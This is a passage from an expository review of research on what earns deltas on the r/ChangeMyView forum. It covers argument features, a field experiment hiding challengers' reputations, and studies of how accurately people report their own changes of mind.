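Tan and colleagues studied what successful replies have in common by comparing pairs of replies, one that earned a delta and one that didn't. In one example, the OP believed that drivers should choose their own speed as long as they weren't reckless. The unsuccessful reply asked who would decide what counts as reckless, and how courts and insurers would work out who had caused a crash. The reply that earned a delta argued that cars moving at very different speeds endanger each other, and described how quickly a driver doing 65 mph catches up with one doing 40.

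### Pairs of similar replies

For each line of argument that earned a delta, the team looked under the same post for an unsuccessful one whose opening reply used the most similar vocabulary. If A and B are the sets of words in the two opening replies, leaving out words like "the" and "of", then

similarity = (number of words in both A and B) / (number of words in A or B)

If two replies each use 60 different words and share 20 of them, their similarity is 20/100, or 0.2. The team dropped opening replies of fewer than 50 words because some only ask the OP to clarify something. Matching on vocabulary keeps the topic roughly constant, so the remaining differences lie more in how the challengers put their case. But the two replies about speeding share many words and still make different arguments, so the matching doesn't fully control for content.

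The team then trained a model to predict which reply in each pair earned the delta and tested it on 807 new pairs, where guessing would be right half the time. The model was right in 65.1% of pairs when it used only measures of how much a reply's words overlapped with the OP's. A baseline model that used the individual words in the reply was right in 59.6%, and choosing the longer reply did about as well as the baseline.

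One way to picture these scores is to imagine a model that is certain of the winner in a share k of the pairs and flips a coin for the rest. Its accuracy would be k + (1 − k)/2, so

k = 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 65.1% is equivalent to identifying the delta-winning reply in about 30% of the pairs and guessing on the rest. The baseline's 59.6% is equivalent to identifying it in about 19%. By this measure, the model missed most of what decides between two similar replies. Wording may still matter more than this result suggests, because counts of shared words are crude and a better reader might find more in the same texts. The design also can't measure the effect of anything the two replies have in common. If every challenger under a post made the same excellent argument, comparing their replies wouldn't show how much that argument mattered.

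Winning replies shared a smaller proportion of their content words with the OP's post than losing ones did, which suggests they brought in something new. They also contained more links and calmer language. All three differences remained when Tan and colleagues cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter. The researchers don't claim that any of these features causes an OP to give a delta.

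### Judging an argument without looking at its delta

To test whether deltas go to better arguments, researchers need a standard of quality that doesn't depend on which reply earned the delta. If "better" just means "earned a delta", the claim is true by definition.

One way to judge a reply's quality is by logicians' criteria, under which an argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, bear on the conclusion, and together give enough reason to draw it. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) uses a collection of posts from debate websites that three experts had scored from 1 to 3 on these criteria and a dozen others. The experts agreed only moderately. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.51 for overall quality and 0.26 for emotional appeal. Deltas could therefore match one expert's ratings imperfectly even if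 original posters rewarded only quality.

The fuller list of criteria includes the author's credibility and whether the language is appropriate, so courtesy can raise a reply's score. The three logical criteria are more useful for judging the quality of an argument separately from its courtesy.

By those criteria, a judge could reasonably prefer the losing reply about speeding. The challenger pointed out that the OP's exception for reckless driving needs a standard, which speed limits supply. But the OP had argued that comfortable drivers are better drivers, and the winning reply directly addressed safety. Jo and colleagues argue that persuasiveness depends heavily on how an argument connects with the opinion holder's reasoning. A reply can therefore suit one OP without being the best argument for everybody.

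The obvious way to test whether good arguments earn deltas is to have experts rate replies from the forum without knowing which earned them, then compare the ratings with the deltas, but such a study is hard to find. *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (2025) examines both quality and persuasiveness, but it takes its quality scores from one collection of arguments and its deltas from another, so it can't show whether OPs reward the replies that judges rate highly. The evidence that good arguments earn deltas is therefore indirect, and comes mostly from features that tend to accompany good arguments.

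### Links, statistics and length

Priniski and Horne measured the use of evidence by counting links to outside sites and terms such as "data" and "%". Threads with more comments containing links had more comments that earned deltas. The coefficient was 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), or about 1.4 times as many such comments for each unit of the predictor, presumably one standard deviation. Statistical language was associated with more deltas in total but had no clear relation to the number of comments that earned one.

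These are totals for whole threads, so the link may have been in one reply while the delta went to another. The paper's other estimates allow a rough check. Threads on topics other than social and moral issues averaged about 268 comments, of which 16 (6%) contained a link. An average of 1.9 comments per thread earned a delta, and about 0.28 of those (14%) contained a link. Awarded comments therefore had links more than twice as often as comments in general, though most had none. Part of the gap must arise because the comparison group includes short asides and the OP's own answers.

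Length is the feature most consistently associated with a delta. Dayter and Messerli's *Persuasive language and features of formality on the R/CHANGEMYVIEW subreddit* reports that, in a collection of comments from 2013 to 2020, those with a delta averaged 239 words and the rest 109. In *An Inclusive, Real-World Investigation of Persuasion in Language and Verbal Behavior*, Ta, Boyd and colleagues compared 9,020 direct replies, about half of them with a delta, from posts where the OP had given at least one. Longer replies did better, as did those that were harder to read and those that were more analytic in style. Replies that used "I" more often did slightly worse, and so did replies with more emotional wording, whether positive or negative.

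Their largest single result was that replies with a less varied vocabulary did much better. This is probably mostly an effect of length, and not, as they suggest, of repeated words helping readers follow an argument. They measured variety as the number of different words divided by the total number of words, a ratio that falls as any text gets longer. When Tan and colleagues trimmed their pairs to equal length, the winners had the more varied vocabulary. Dayter and Messerli, who chose unsuccessful comments of about the same average length as the successful ones, also found slightly more variety in the successful ones.

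Length may help because a longer reply has room for more evidence and more separate points, any one of which might earn the delta. Ta and colleagues cite earlier research in which a larger number of arguments persuaded people even when the arguments were weak. A long reply also shows the OP that the writer made an effort. The effect of length is therefore compatible with all three readings of a delta.

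The habits of the people who earn the most deltas fit the good-argument reading better. *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView* compares them with equally active users who persuade less often. Top earners gave more outside evidence, reasoned more from morality, wrote longer comments and used less informal language. They also stayed closer in meaning to what the OP had written. This is consistent with the finding that winning replies share a smaller proportion of their words with the OP's post, since a reply can address the OP's point in different words. But the comparison is between people, and top earners differ from other users in more than their writing. For instance, a large delta total appears beside their names, and that alone may win them some deltas.

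### Similarity, concession and shared values

Monti and colleagues used software to detect nine kinds of social intent in comments on social and political posts. Comments that conveyed knowledge had 119% higher odds of earning a delta than comments that didn't. The odds were 80% higher for comments that expressed similarity and 65% higher for those that expressed trust. Odds are the chance of earning a delta divided by the chance of not earning one, but because only about 1% of comments earn a delta, doubling the odds nearly doubles the chance.

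These labels can mislead. "Knowledge", which had the largest effect of the three, covers logical reasoning, facts and cited sources, so its effect supports the good-argument reading at least as much as a social one. "Trust" includes a challenger's trust in some third party, and doesn't show that the OP trusted the challenger. "Similarity" is the most clearly social label, and includes remarks such as "I'm glad to know we agree on this". Even the best-fitting model predicted deltas poorly, with an adjusted pseudo-R² of 0.023, where 0 means that the predictors add nothing.

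Comments that expressed admiration, appreciation or gratitude had slightly lower odds of earning a delta, which counts against the idea that OPs reward flattery. Monti and colleagues think many of these comments came from people who agreed with the OP and weren't trying to change their view. However, posts that led to a delta were 46% more likely than other posts to contain words of appreciation or gratitude from the OP. Polite people may give deltas more freely, or people who approach a discussion with respect may be more willing to reconsider.

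Freeborn and colleagues had a language model label each reply with any of ten rhetorical strategies. Conceding and compromising had the largest positive coefficient (+0.86), followed by building empathy and rapport (+0.39). Using logic and evidence had a small negative coefficient (−0.16), and challenging the other person's assumptions had a larger negative one (−0.37). In an ordinary logistic model, a coefficient of +0.86 would multiply the odds by e^0.86, or about 2.4. Such conversions are only a rough guide here because this model also lets each strategy's effect vary with a forecast of how the thread will end.

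The negative result for logic may not contradict the positive results for links and knowledge. Logic was the most common strategy in the data, and Freeborn and colleagues warn that the label may capture passing mentions of evidence rather than its effective use. A reply that cites evidence and also concedes a point to the OP receives both labels, so the −0.16 describes what evidence adds after the model accounts for the concession.

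Other findings on concession are mixed. Dayter and Messerli summarise an earlier study in which Hidey and colleagues found that comments that earned deltas expressed more agreement near the beginning. Musi, Ghosh and Muresan found that concessions within arguments were about equally common in winning and losing ones.

A challenger who concedes a point also asks the OP to change less of their view. The challenger who won Liz Weeks's delta, for example, accepted her principle about gifts. The coefficient for concession may therefore partly measure how small a change the challenger requested rather than courtesy.

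Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh studied common ground in values. They had a language model rate each comment for 19 basic values, such as achievement or concern for other people, and measured how far apart the OP and the challenger were. In the first exchange, this distance had no clear relation to deltas. Over the whole conversation, each additional standard deviation of distance went with 32% lower odds of a delta (a coefficient of −0.38). The distance between the OP's values and those the challenger usually expressed in other threads had only a slight relation to deltas, with 8% lower odds per standard deviation (−0.08).

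Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh suggest that successful challengers come to stress what the OP cares about. But the figures would look the same if OPs who were changing their minds started to voice the challenger's values, which would make alignment a result of persuasion rather than its cause. Exchanges that ended in a delta were also longer, averaging 3.8 comments compared with 2.6 for those that didn't. The researchers chose not to adjust for length because they thought it might be part of how alignment develops.

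The table puts the effect sizes on one scale, but they can't be ranked fairly because some rows compare comments that have a feature with comments that lack it, while others show the effect of one extra unit of a score.

| Feature of the reply | Odds of a delta multiplied by | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Conveys knowledge | 2.19 | Monti and colleagues |
| Expresses similarity | 1.80 | Monti and colleagues |
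| Expresses trust | 1.65 | Monti and colleagues |
| Concedes or compromises | about 2.4 | Freeborn and colleagues |
| Builds empathy and rapport | about 1.5 | Freeborn and colleagues |
| Uses logic and evidence | about 0.85 | Freeborn and colleagues |
| Challenges assumptions | about 0.69 | Freeborn and colleagues |
| Longer, per unit | 1.23 | Ta and colleagues |
| More analytic, per unit | 1.10 | Ta and colleagues |
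| Values further apart over the whole exchange, per standard deviation | 0.68 | Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh |
| Challenger's usual values further from the OP's, per standard deviation | 0.92 | Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh |

### Formal and informal language

Research on advertising and political speeches gave Dayter and Messerli reason to expect casual, simple language to persuade better than formal language. They compared 54,680 comments that had earned a delta with 500,000 that hadn't, on features such as sentence length, hedges, imperatives and connecting words like "furthermore". Sentences averaged 19.8 words in the successful comments and 19.4 in the others, and words averaged 5.1 and 5.0 letters respectively.

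With so many comments, even trivial differences pass a test of statistical significance, so Dayter and Messerli also reported an effect size:

A = the probability that a random comment with a delta has more of the feature than a random comment without one

A value of 0.5 means no difference (ties count as half). The values ranged from 0.43 to 0.55. The lowest was for first-person pronouns, which were slightly less common in successful comments, in line with what Ta and colleagues found.

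So formality doesn't distinguish replies that earn deltas from replies that don't. This is weaker evidence about courtesy, because people can be courteous in slang or insulting in formal prose. It also comes from a forum where nearly everyone writes in a similar, fairly formal way. Moderators delete hostile comments, and Dayter and Messerli left out comments flagged for breaking the rules. The data therefore can't show how OPs would have responded to the rudest replies, and they probably understate how much rudeness lowers a challenger's chance of earning a delta.

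### Does courtesy change minds or only make the award easier?

Suppose that courteous replies really do earn more deltas. The courtesy may have helped OPs to change their minds, or it may only have made them readier to give the award. The delta rate mixes the two together:

P(delta) = P(changed) × P(delta if changed) + P(unchanged) × P(delta if unchanged)

A researcher with only the forum's records sees only the left-hand side. An invented example with 100 replies of each kind shows why that isn't enough.

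| | Curt replies | Courteous replies, if courtesy persuades | Courteous replies, if courtesy only eases the award |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPs who change their view | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Changed OPs who give a delta | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Unchanged OPs who give a delta | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Deltas | 6 | 12 | 12 |

Deltas double in both courteous columns, but the number of people who changed their minds doubles in only one of them and stays the same in the last column. Not all of the extra deltas in the last column are false, because three come from OPs who had changed their view but would have kept quiet about it if the challenger had been curt.

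Courtesy might also correlate with deltas without helping to earn them. A challenger with a strong case can concede small points without weakening it, and an OP who is already wavering may write warmly and receive warm replies. Comparing two replies under one post removes differences between posts, but the two challengers still differ in knowledge, skill and the strength of their arguments. More data would make the estimate of the correlation more precise but leave its cause just as uncertain.

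An experiment could settle part of this by randomly giving OPs either a curt or a courteous version of the same argument. If the courteous version earned more deltas, courtesy would be the cause. But counting deltas alone would not distinguish between the last two columns of the table. That would require asking OPs in private what they thought before and after reading the argument.

### What members say about motives and norms

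Jhaver, Vora and Bruckman interviewed 15 forum members for *Designing for Civil Conversations* (2017) about the design and social norms that let the forum work well. According to Dayter and Messerli's summary, people who replied to posts wanted to earn deltas, change opinions, join discussions that interested them and learn how to persuade. OPs wanted to gather information from many people, or to have a conversation they couldn't have face to face. Members also said that many OPs wanted to air their views rather than change them, and that views on some topics were harder to change than on others.

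Fifteen people are too few to show how common any of these motives is, but the motives help explain some awards. An OP who came for information may give a delta for learning something, even if it doesn't bear on the opinion in the post. Challengers who want deltas have a reason to ask for them.

Dayter and Messerli read a random sample of passages about persuasion and changing views from comments that had earned a delta, and in some of them the challenger asked for a delta or asked whether the OP's view had changed. One challenger complained that the OP had said "No, no, no!" to everyone who had tried. The word "delta" was also 51% more frequent in successful comments than in unsuccessful ones. Asking may work, but challengers also edit their comments after winning, perhaps sometimes to thank the OP, and a word count would include those thanks along with the requests. Even when a request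 works, it may have pressured an unconvinced OP into awarding a delta, or reminded a convinced OP of a rule they had forgotten.

In many of the passages, members treated facts and evidence as the proper way to change a mind, and some challengers denied that they were trying to "persuade" anyone. One distinguished being convinced by better reasoning from being persuaded, which could happen through pandering or bribery. Given this norm, an OP won over by a challenger's kindness may still prefer to credit the evidence when explaining the delta.

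Reciprocity, the habit of returning a favour, is a plausible reason for some awards, but none of these studies measures it. Monti and colleagues use the word to mean that a comment matches the intent of the post, as when a challenger answers an appeal to power with another. Their figures on praise give no sign that OPs reward compliments. OPs don't seem to reward effort either, since the longest one-to-one exchanges earned no deltas, but this is weak evidence because in most of those exchanges nothing had persuaded the OP. To measure reciprocity, a researcher would have to vary how much effort a challenger appeared to have made while keeping the argument the same, and check whether OPs awarded more deltas without changing their private opinions any more.

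## What happened when challengers' reputations were hidden

A large delta total beside a username may itself help a challenger win deltas, but this is hard to establish from past threads because people who argue well also collect high totals. Manzoor and colleagues tested it with an experiment on the live forum from 27 December 2020 to 5 March 2021. They hid the delta totals of a random half of the challengers who had them and compared how often the two halves earned deltas.

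The forum's moderators agreed to the experiment and gave the researchers moderator powers. Carnegie Mellon University's ethics board also approved the experiment. The researchers didn't ask users for consent. They argued that the benefits outweighed the possible harm, which they limited by keeping the experiment short.

### How the experiment worked

The sample was 19,965 challengers who had already earned at least one delta. The researchers sorted them into seven bands by number of deltas, from 1–9 up to 100 or more, and picked half of each band at random. Sorting them first ensured that the very successful challengers, only 72 of whom had 100 deltas or more, were split evenly between the two groups.

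A program then deleted the number beside each selected username. DeltaBot restores the number whenever a user earns another delta, so the program ran every minute to delete it again. A challenger with a hidden total of 150 looked the same to an OP as one who had never earned a delta.

The researchers measured each challenger's own delta rate:

delta rate = posts on which the challenger earned the OP's delta / posts the challenger replied to directly

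The effect of hiding status is the average rate among challengers whose status was hidden minus the average among those in the same band whose status was visible. Each challenger has equal weight, however many posts they replied to.

### Who gained and who lost

Hiding status had no detectable effect on the average challenger. The researchers then divided the challengers into three groups and found effects in opposite directions. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if hiding status had no effect. The intervals are approximate, calculated from the published estimates and p-values.

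| Status before the experiment | Challengers | Change in delta rate when hidden (percentage points) | Approximate 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19,965 | −0.06 | −0.3 to +0.2 | 0.680 |
| Low (1–9 deltas) | 18,892 | −0.09 | −0.4 to +0.2 | 0.559 |
| Moderate (10–39) | 844 | +1.20 | +0.3 to +2.1 | 0.010 |
| High (40 or more) | 229 | −2.32 | −4.6 to −0.1 | 0.043 |

When their reputations were hidden, moderate-status challengers succeeded 84% more often, and high-status challengers succeeded 41% less often. Those changes imply that the moderate-status group's success rate rose from about 1.4% to 2.6%, while the high-status group's fell from about 5.7% to 3.3%.

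A total of 120 seems to help a challenger, while 15 seems to be worse than no total at all. Manzoor and colleagues suggest that OPs hardly notice a single-digit number, distrust one in the teens, and respect one above 100. It isn't obvious why an OP would think less of someone for having persuaded 15 people, and nobody asked the OPs about this.

The researchers attribute the lack of an average effect to the two opposite effects cancelling out, but the group sizes suggest a different reason. About 95% of the challengers had low status, so their results almost entirely determine the overall average.

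### How firm the results are

The researchers fixed the seven bands in advance but drew the three groups only after seeing which bands had gone up and which had gone down. Joining neighbouring bands that moved the same way can make chance differences look like effects, and the p-values aren't adjusted for this. Even a simple correction for testing three groups, which lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, would leave the moderate-status result significant but not the high-status one. Of the seven individual bands, only 10–19 deltas (p = 0.036) and 100 or more (p = 0.019) had p-values below 0.05.

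A rough check can avoid the three groups altogether. Divide each band's estimate by its standard error (a measure of how much the estimate would vary by chance), square the result, and add up all seven:

Σ (estimate / standard error)² ≈ 16.9

If hiding status had no effect in any band, a total this large would occur about 2% of the time. So hiding status probably had an effect, though the data show much less clearly which bands it affected and by how much.

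The group averages also look odd beside the raw counts. Moderate-status challengers, hidden and visible together, replied to 6,662 posts and earned deltas on 388 of them, or 5.8%, but the visible half averaged only about 1.4%. The most likely explanation is that many challengers replied to nothing in those ten weeks and were averaged in as zeros, although the paper doesn't say so. If they were, the effect could partly reflect differences in participation. Suppose each half has 100 challengers and every active one has a delta rate of 6%. If 25 are active in one half and 40 in the other, the averages would be 1.5% and 2.4%, even though OPs treated everyone alike.

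Challengers could also notice that their own reputation number was missing. Regulars who noticed might have posted less or put less work into each reply, and the researchers acknowledge that hiding status may have discouraged participation. They randomised people rather than texts, so although challengers with hidden and visible reputations were comparable at the start, the quality of their replies may have differed during the experiment.

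The analysis also assumes that hiding one challenger's status doesn't affect anyone else's chances. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference, and it is likely here because challengers under the same post compete for the OP's attention. For example, two well-known challengers might reply to the same 100 posts and normally earn five deltas each. If hiding one challenger's status moves one delta to the other, they earn four and six. The measured difference is two deltas, twice what the hidden challenger lost, but OPs still gave ten in total. Status would then affect who gets the credit but not how many OPs change their minds. Manzoor and colleagues list interference as a limitation and leave it to future work.

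### Long replies and mental shortcuts

Psychologists distinguish systematic processing, which is working through an argument, from heuristic processing, which is relying on a quick cue such as a brand, an affiliation or a number beside a name. People should rely more on such cues when an argument takes more effort to read, so the researchers checked whether reputation mattered more for challengers who write at length.

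They divided challengers into quarters by average reply length and looked at the two reputation bands with the clearest effects. Among people with 100 or more deltas, hiding status hurt the wordiest quarter by 6.45 percentage points more than the briefest (p = 0.018), which fits the idea that status serves as a mental shortcut. They found no clear pattern among people with 10–19 deltas. The estimate there was about as large in the opposite direction (+6.3 points) but much less precise, so it doesn't rule out an effect of length.

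The evidence for the shortcut is weak. If the 72 people were split evenly, each quarter would have 18, about nine of them with hidden status. Nobody randomised reply length, and people who write long replies may choose different topics or have names that OPs already recognise. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

They also used a program to split each challenger's comment into pieces of up to four sentences and count how many the OP's reply rebutted. OPs rebutted more of what low- and moderate-status challengers had written when the challenger's reputation was visible. They rebutted less of what high-status challengers had written, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. In tests, about 74% of the rebuttals the program flagged were real, and it found fewer than half of those that existed.

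The rebuttals suggest that seeing a challenger's reputation number affects the argument itself, not only whether someone gives a delta as a courtesy at the end. But low-status challengers received more rebuttals when their number was visible and still earned deltas about as often as when it was hidden, so extra rebuttals alone can't explain why a number in the teens would make a challenger less likely to earn a delta.

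### An earlier estimate from a million debates

Manzoor had already studied status with a different team, using only the forum's records. Manzoor, Chen and colleagues estimated in *Influence via Ethos* (2020) that ten more deltas beside a challenger's name raise the chance of success by 31% of the forum's average success rate. The version published in *Management Science* in 2024 gives the same figure.

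The study's data cover 1,026,201 debates from March 2013 to October 2019, according to a talk on the study, *Equitable Persuasion in Incentivized Deliberation* (Manzoor, 2020). A debate is one challenger's reply to a post and the exchange that follows. About 3.5% of debates succeeded, so a 31% increase is about 1.1 percentage points. The estimate in the talk is slightly smaller, at 26%, or 0.91 points.

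Persuasive people earn more deltas, so status looks influential in such records even if OPs ignore it. The researchers compared replies under the same post and adjusted for the share of earlier debates each challenger had won. These steps did not account for anything that changed over time, such as a challenger becoming a better writer.

They dealt with this by using an instrumental variable, which is something that raises or lowers a person's status for reasons unrelated to how persuasive they are now. Theirs was the challenger's average place in the queue of replies to earlier posts. Because early replies earn deltas more often, someone who usually replied second will tend to have more deltas than an equally good arguer who usually replied tenth. In its simplest form, the calculation is

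effect of one delta of status = difference in present success / difference in status

where both differences are between people who used to reply early and people who used to reply late. Suppose the early group has 20 deltas each and the late group ten, and both now reply from the same place in the queue. If the early group wins 4.5% of its debates and the late group 3.5%, ten deltas of status are worth one percentage point.

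This works only if a challenger's past positions in the queue affect their current success through status alone. In *Influence via Ethos*, another talk on the study, Manzoor (2021) discusses two ways this could fail. Challengers might choose posts where they expect to reply early, so the researchers adjusted for their position in the current queue. More motivated challengers might both reply early and write better arguments, so the researchers trained neural networks to predict status, success and the other measures from the post and the text of the reply, then analysed only the variation that the networks couldn't predict.

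Adjusting for the text helps only if a challenger's motivation shows in it. A habitually quick challenger may also answer the OP's follow-up questions sooner, while the OP is still interested, and the reply needn't reveal that. Growing skill is a less serious worry, because Manzoor found no clear sign that challengers win more often as they gain experience.

### Why the two results fit poorly together

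In the earlier study's model, every ten additional deltas have the same effect on a challenger's success rate. Under that model, hiding a total of 15 should lower the rate by about 1.6 percentage points, but in the experiment, hiding totals of 10 to 19 raised it by about 1.2 points. Hiding a total of 100 should lower it by about 11 points, which is more than the 5.7% that high-status challengers averaged when their totals were visible. The experiment's estimated drop for people with 100 or more deltas was 2.4 points.

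The results may differ partly because the earlier study's average gives each debate equal weight, so busy regulars influence it heavily, while the experiment's average gives each challenger equal weight. High-status challengers were about 1% of the people in the experiment but made 26% of the challenges. An average over debates could therefore show that status helps even if moderate delta totals hurt. The comparisons also differ, because a challenger who goes from 50 deltas to 60 still has a number on display, while the experiment removed the number.

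The experiment gives better evidence of cause because it hid the delta totals of randomly chosen challengers, while the earlier study relies on an assumption about queue positions that nobody can fully check. But the experiment had few people at the levels where it found effects. Both studies suggest that a very high total helps. Their results differ for totals between 10 and 39, and the experiment's result in that range needs to be repeated with groups chosen in advance.

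### What a status effect says about deltas

If showing challengers' reputations changes who earns deltas for equally good replies, then deltas don't measure argument quality alone, even if expert ratings of the arguments matched most awards. The experiment makes this likely but doesn't quite prove it, because some challengers may have changed how they wrote or how often they took part when their reputation numbers were hidden.

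The awards may still be sincere, because trust in a challenger can change a belief. Suppose the OP in the hospital thread thought there was a 30% chance that hospitals admit obese patients who are in immediate danger, and a challenger said that they do. By the standard rule for updating a probability,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the challenger saying so if it's true / chance of saying so if it's false)

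If the OP thinks an unknown challenger is 1.5 times as likely to say this if it's true than if it's false, the 30% rises to 39%. If the OP puts that ratio at 4 for a challenger with a long record, it rises to 63%. The same sentence then persuades the OP only when it comes from the challenger with the long record, and a delta awarded to that challenger would reflect a real change of belief.

A challenger's delta count is a weak sign of reliability, however. During the experiment, high-status challengers earned deltas on 6.5% of the posts they challenged, and low-status challengers on 5.8%. The high-status group posted far more often, with about 43 challenges each in ten weeks compared with about one each for the low-status group. An OP who takes a total of 150 deltas as proof of expertise may be giving someone credit mainly for posting often, though the OP's change of mind can still be sincere.

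Belief change prompted by a challenger's reputation may not last. In the theory that Manzoor draws on, attitude change that comes from a quick cue tends to be short-lived, while change that comes from working through an argument lasts longer. If OPs use status as a shortcut, they could honestly award deltas for changes in belief that don't last long. Neither study followed OPs to check whether their new views persisted.

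Earning a delta also changes the conditions for earning the next one. *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (Dambanemuya, Romero and Horvát, 2024) compared challengers who earned a delta with challengers under the same posts who used similar words but didn't earn one. After the award, the number of replies received grew by about 2.2 more for winners than for the others. Before the award, winners had already written more replies per reply received, and adding this ratio to a language-based model raised its AUC from 0.648 to 0.701. Dambanemuya and colleagues don't claim that a challenger's position in the discussion causes success, and someone who writes more replies has more chances to win.

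Researchers studying which replies persuade should record each challenger's status at the time of the reply. Otherwise, they may credit long comments and links for deltas that well-known regulars earned partly through their reputation. An AI account that builds up a delta total could gain the same advantage.

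## How accurately people report their own changes of mind

An OP who awards a delta claims that their view has changed and that a particular reply changed it. Nobody rated the OP's view beforehand, so researchers who use deltas take both claims on trust. Survey researchers and psychologists have tested similar claims by asking people how they changed and comparing their answers with measured changes. People are often wrong, sometimes reporting changes that didn't happen and sometimes overlooking ones that did.

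### Asking people directly

In 2017 a polling firm asked 575 registered voters in Alabama whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the US Senate, made them more or less likely to support him. About 29% said "more likely", and many commentators believed them. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) think these voters meant that they supported Moore anyway. Survey researchers call it response substitution when people answer a question about how their attitude changed by saying what their attitude is.

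To check such answers, one needs to know the true effect of the information. For one person it is

effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

where Y(1) is the person's attitude if they know the information and Y(0) is their attitude if they don't. Nobody can observe both in the same person. But an experiment can estimate the average effect by giving the information to a random half of the participants and comparing the two halves.

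In one test, Graham and Coppock asked people about Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a fellow legislator had accused of sexual harassment. Few people outside his district had heard of him. One group read a profile that included the accusation and said whether the accusation made them more or less likely to support him. Other participants read the profile either with or without the accusation and rated their likelihood of supporting him on a seven-point scale. They then answered again as if they had read the other version.

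| Method | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 87% less likely, 2% more likely | 24% less likely, 19% more likely |
| Real rating compared with imagined rating | −0.49 points | −1.07 points |
| Experiment | +0.02 points | −2.01 points |

Answers to the direct question suggested that the accusation reduced support for Cornish among Democrats and hardly at all among Republicans. The experiment showed the reverse. Democrats probably had little support for Cornish, a Republican, to begin with, and most of them seem to have used the direct question to express disapproval.

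The paper recommends the counterfactual format, shown in the table's middle row. The researcher asks for the person's current attitude, then asks what it would have been without the information, and takes the difference. Across ten pieces of information and two parties, the direct question pointed in the opposite direction from the experiment in 12 of 20 comparisons, while the counterfactual format did so in three. *Errata*, a later correction to the paper, adds that in two of those three cases neither estimate was distinguishable from zero.

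Some of the 12 reversals are less serious than they seem. The study that supplied eight of the ten pieces of information had only 417 participants, and when a true effect is close to zero, the sign of the estimate is largely due to chance. The amount of change people reported is harder to explain this way. After reading a list of provisions in the 2017 tax law, 70% of Republicans said it made them more supportive and 58% of Democrats said it made them less so. The experiment found only small effects, which were not statistically significant in either party.

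A further test supports response substitution as part of the explanation. Participants who could first state how much they supported a person or policy were 10 percentage points less likely to report that the information had changed their attitude. The corrected drops were 13.5 points among Democrats, 7.9 among Republicans and 2.2 among independents.

A larger survey found the same gap between the two formats. In June 2023, after Donald Trump was indicted for allegedly mishandling classified documents, Barari, Coppock and colleagues randomly assigned 5,011 Americans to one format or the other (*Did Trump's Indictments Rally His Base?*, 2025). Among Republican primary voters asked directly, 43% said the indictment made them more likely to vote for him in the primary, and 16% said less likely. Those given the counterfactual format put their chance of voting for him at 64.1% on average and thought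 it would have been 65.7% without the indictment. Nearly everyone had already heard the news, so the researchers couldn't run an experiment to show which answer was right.

The counterfactual format still relies on people's guesses about themselves. In six of Graham and Coppock's 20 comparisons, its estimates differed from the experimental results by more than chance would readily explain. In the Cornish test, Republicans underestimated by almost a point how much their own support had fallen.

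Researchers still ask people directly whether their views have changed. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026) compared a chatbot, an essay and a game that promoted recycling or public transport. Afterwards, 79% of the chatbot group said the behaviour had become more important to them, compared with 29% of the essay group and 14% of the game group. Nobody reported a decrease. Most participants already recycled often or used public transport regularly, so some may have been reporting that they cared about the behaviour, not that they cared more than before. This was presumably about as likely in all three groups, so the differences between them are more trustworthy than the 79% itself.

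### How far this applies to a delta

Like the direct question, a delta records that a view changed but not what the view was before or after. But applying the figure of 12 in 20 to the forum would be a mistake, because people in these surveys mostly exaggerated in the direction they already leaned. Supporters said they had become more supportive, whereas an OP who awards a delta is conceding something to an opponent.

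On the forum, an OP who wants to restate an opinion can withhold the delta. Suppose the OP in the hospital thread had dropped from +3 to +1 and still favoured forced admission. They might have thought "no, I still believe this" and awarded nothing despite the two-point change. Response substitution would then have led to a missed award.

An OP could also award a delta without having changed their mind, if they wanted to express an opinion about the reply. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) tested a chatbot that adapted its arguments to people's physiological signals. Interviews showed a gap between how convincing participants rated the chatbot and how far their opinions had moved. One participant said the chatbot "didn't change my mind" because they already held a very strong opinion, but thought its points were quite valid.

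That participant could give both answers because an interviewer was listening. An OP can also write both answers, but DeltaBot counts only the delta. Upvotes give OPs another way to praise a reply. This may prevent some false deltas in the same way that asking about support first reduced reports of change in Graham and Coppock's surveys.

### Forgetting the earlier view

People can't report a change of mind without some idea of what they used to think. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) tested how well students remember their earlier beliefs. At the start of a semester, students rated their belief that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, from 1 (complete disbelief) to 9 (complete belief). The researchers invited back only those who had answered 1–3 or 7–9. Six to eleven weeks later, these students read a text of about 1,900 words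 that argued for one side. They then rated their belief again and tried to recall their original answer.

The first experiment had 128 students and the second had 117. In the table, the researchers reversed the believers' ratings so that 1 is the most extreme view on either side and higher numbers are more moderate.

| Experiment and text | Original rating | Rating after reading | Original rating as recalled |
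|---|---|---|---|
| First, text against the student's view | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| First, text for the student's view | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Second, text against the student's view | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Second, text for the student's view | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, students who read an opposing text changed their beliefs by 1.79 points, but their own recollections implied a change of only 0.44 points.

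That comparison slightly exaggerates the failure of memory. People chosen for extreme answers tend to give milder ones the next time, whatever they read in between, and even students who read a text on their own side became more moderate. Subtracting the second group's figures from the first removes most of this. The opposing text then accounts for 1.37 points of belief change and 0.93 points of error in recall:

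0.93 / 1.37 ≈ 0.68

The same calculation for the second experiment gives 0.62, so roughly two-thirds of the change the text caused also appeared in students' memories of what they had thought before reading it.

Wolfe and Williams suggest that people reconstruct an earlier belief from whatever is in their minds now, perhaps because they assume their beliefs are stable. Students who understood or remembered the text better were no more accurate about their earlier beliefs. But the researchers didn't ask the students whether they had changed their minds. A student might have known their belief had changed and still misjudged the number they had chosen two months earlier, in a survey full of unrelated questions.

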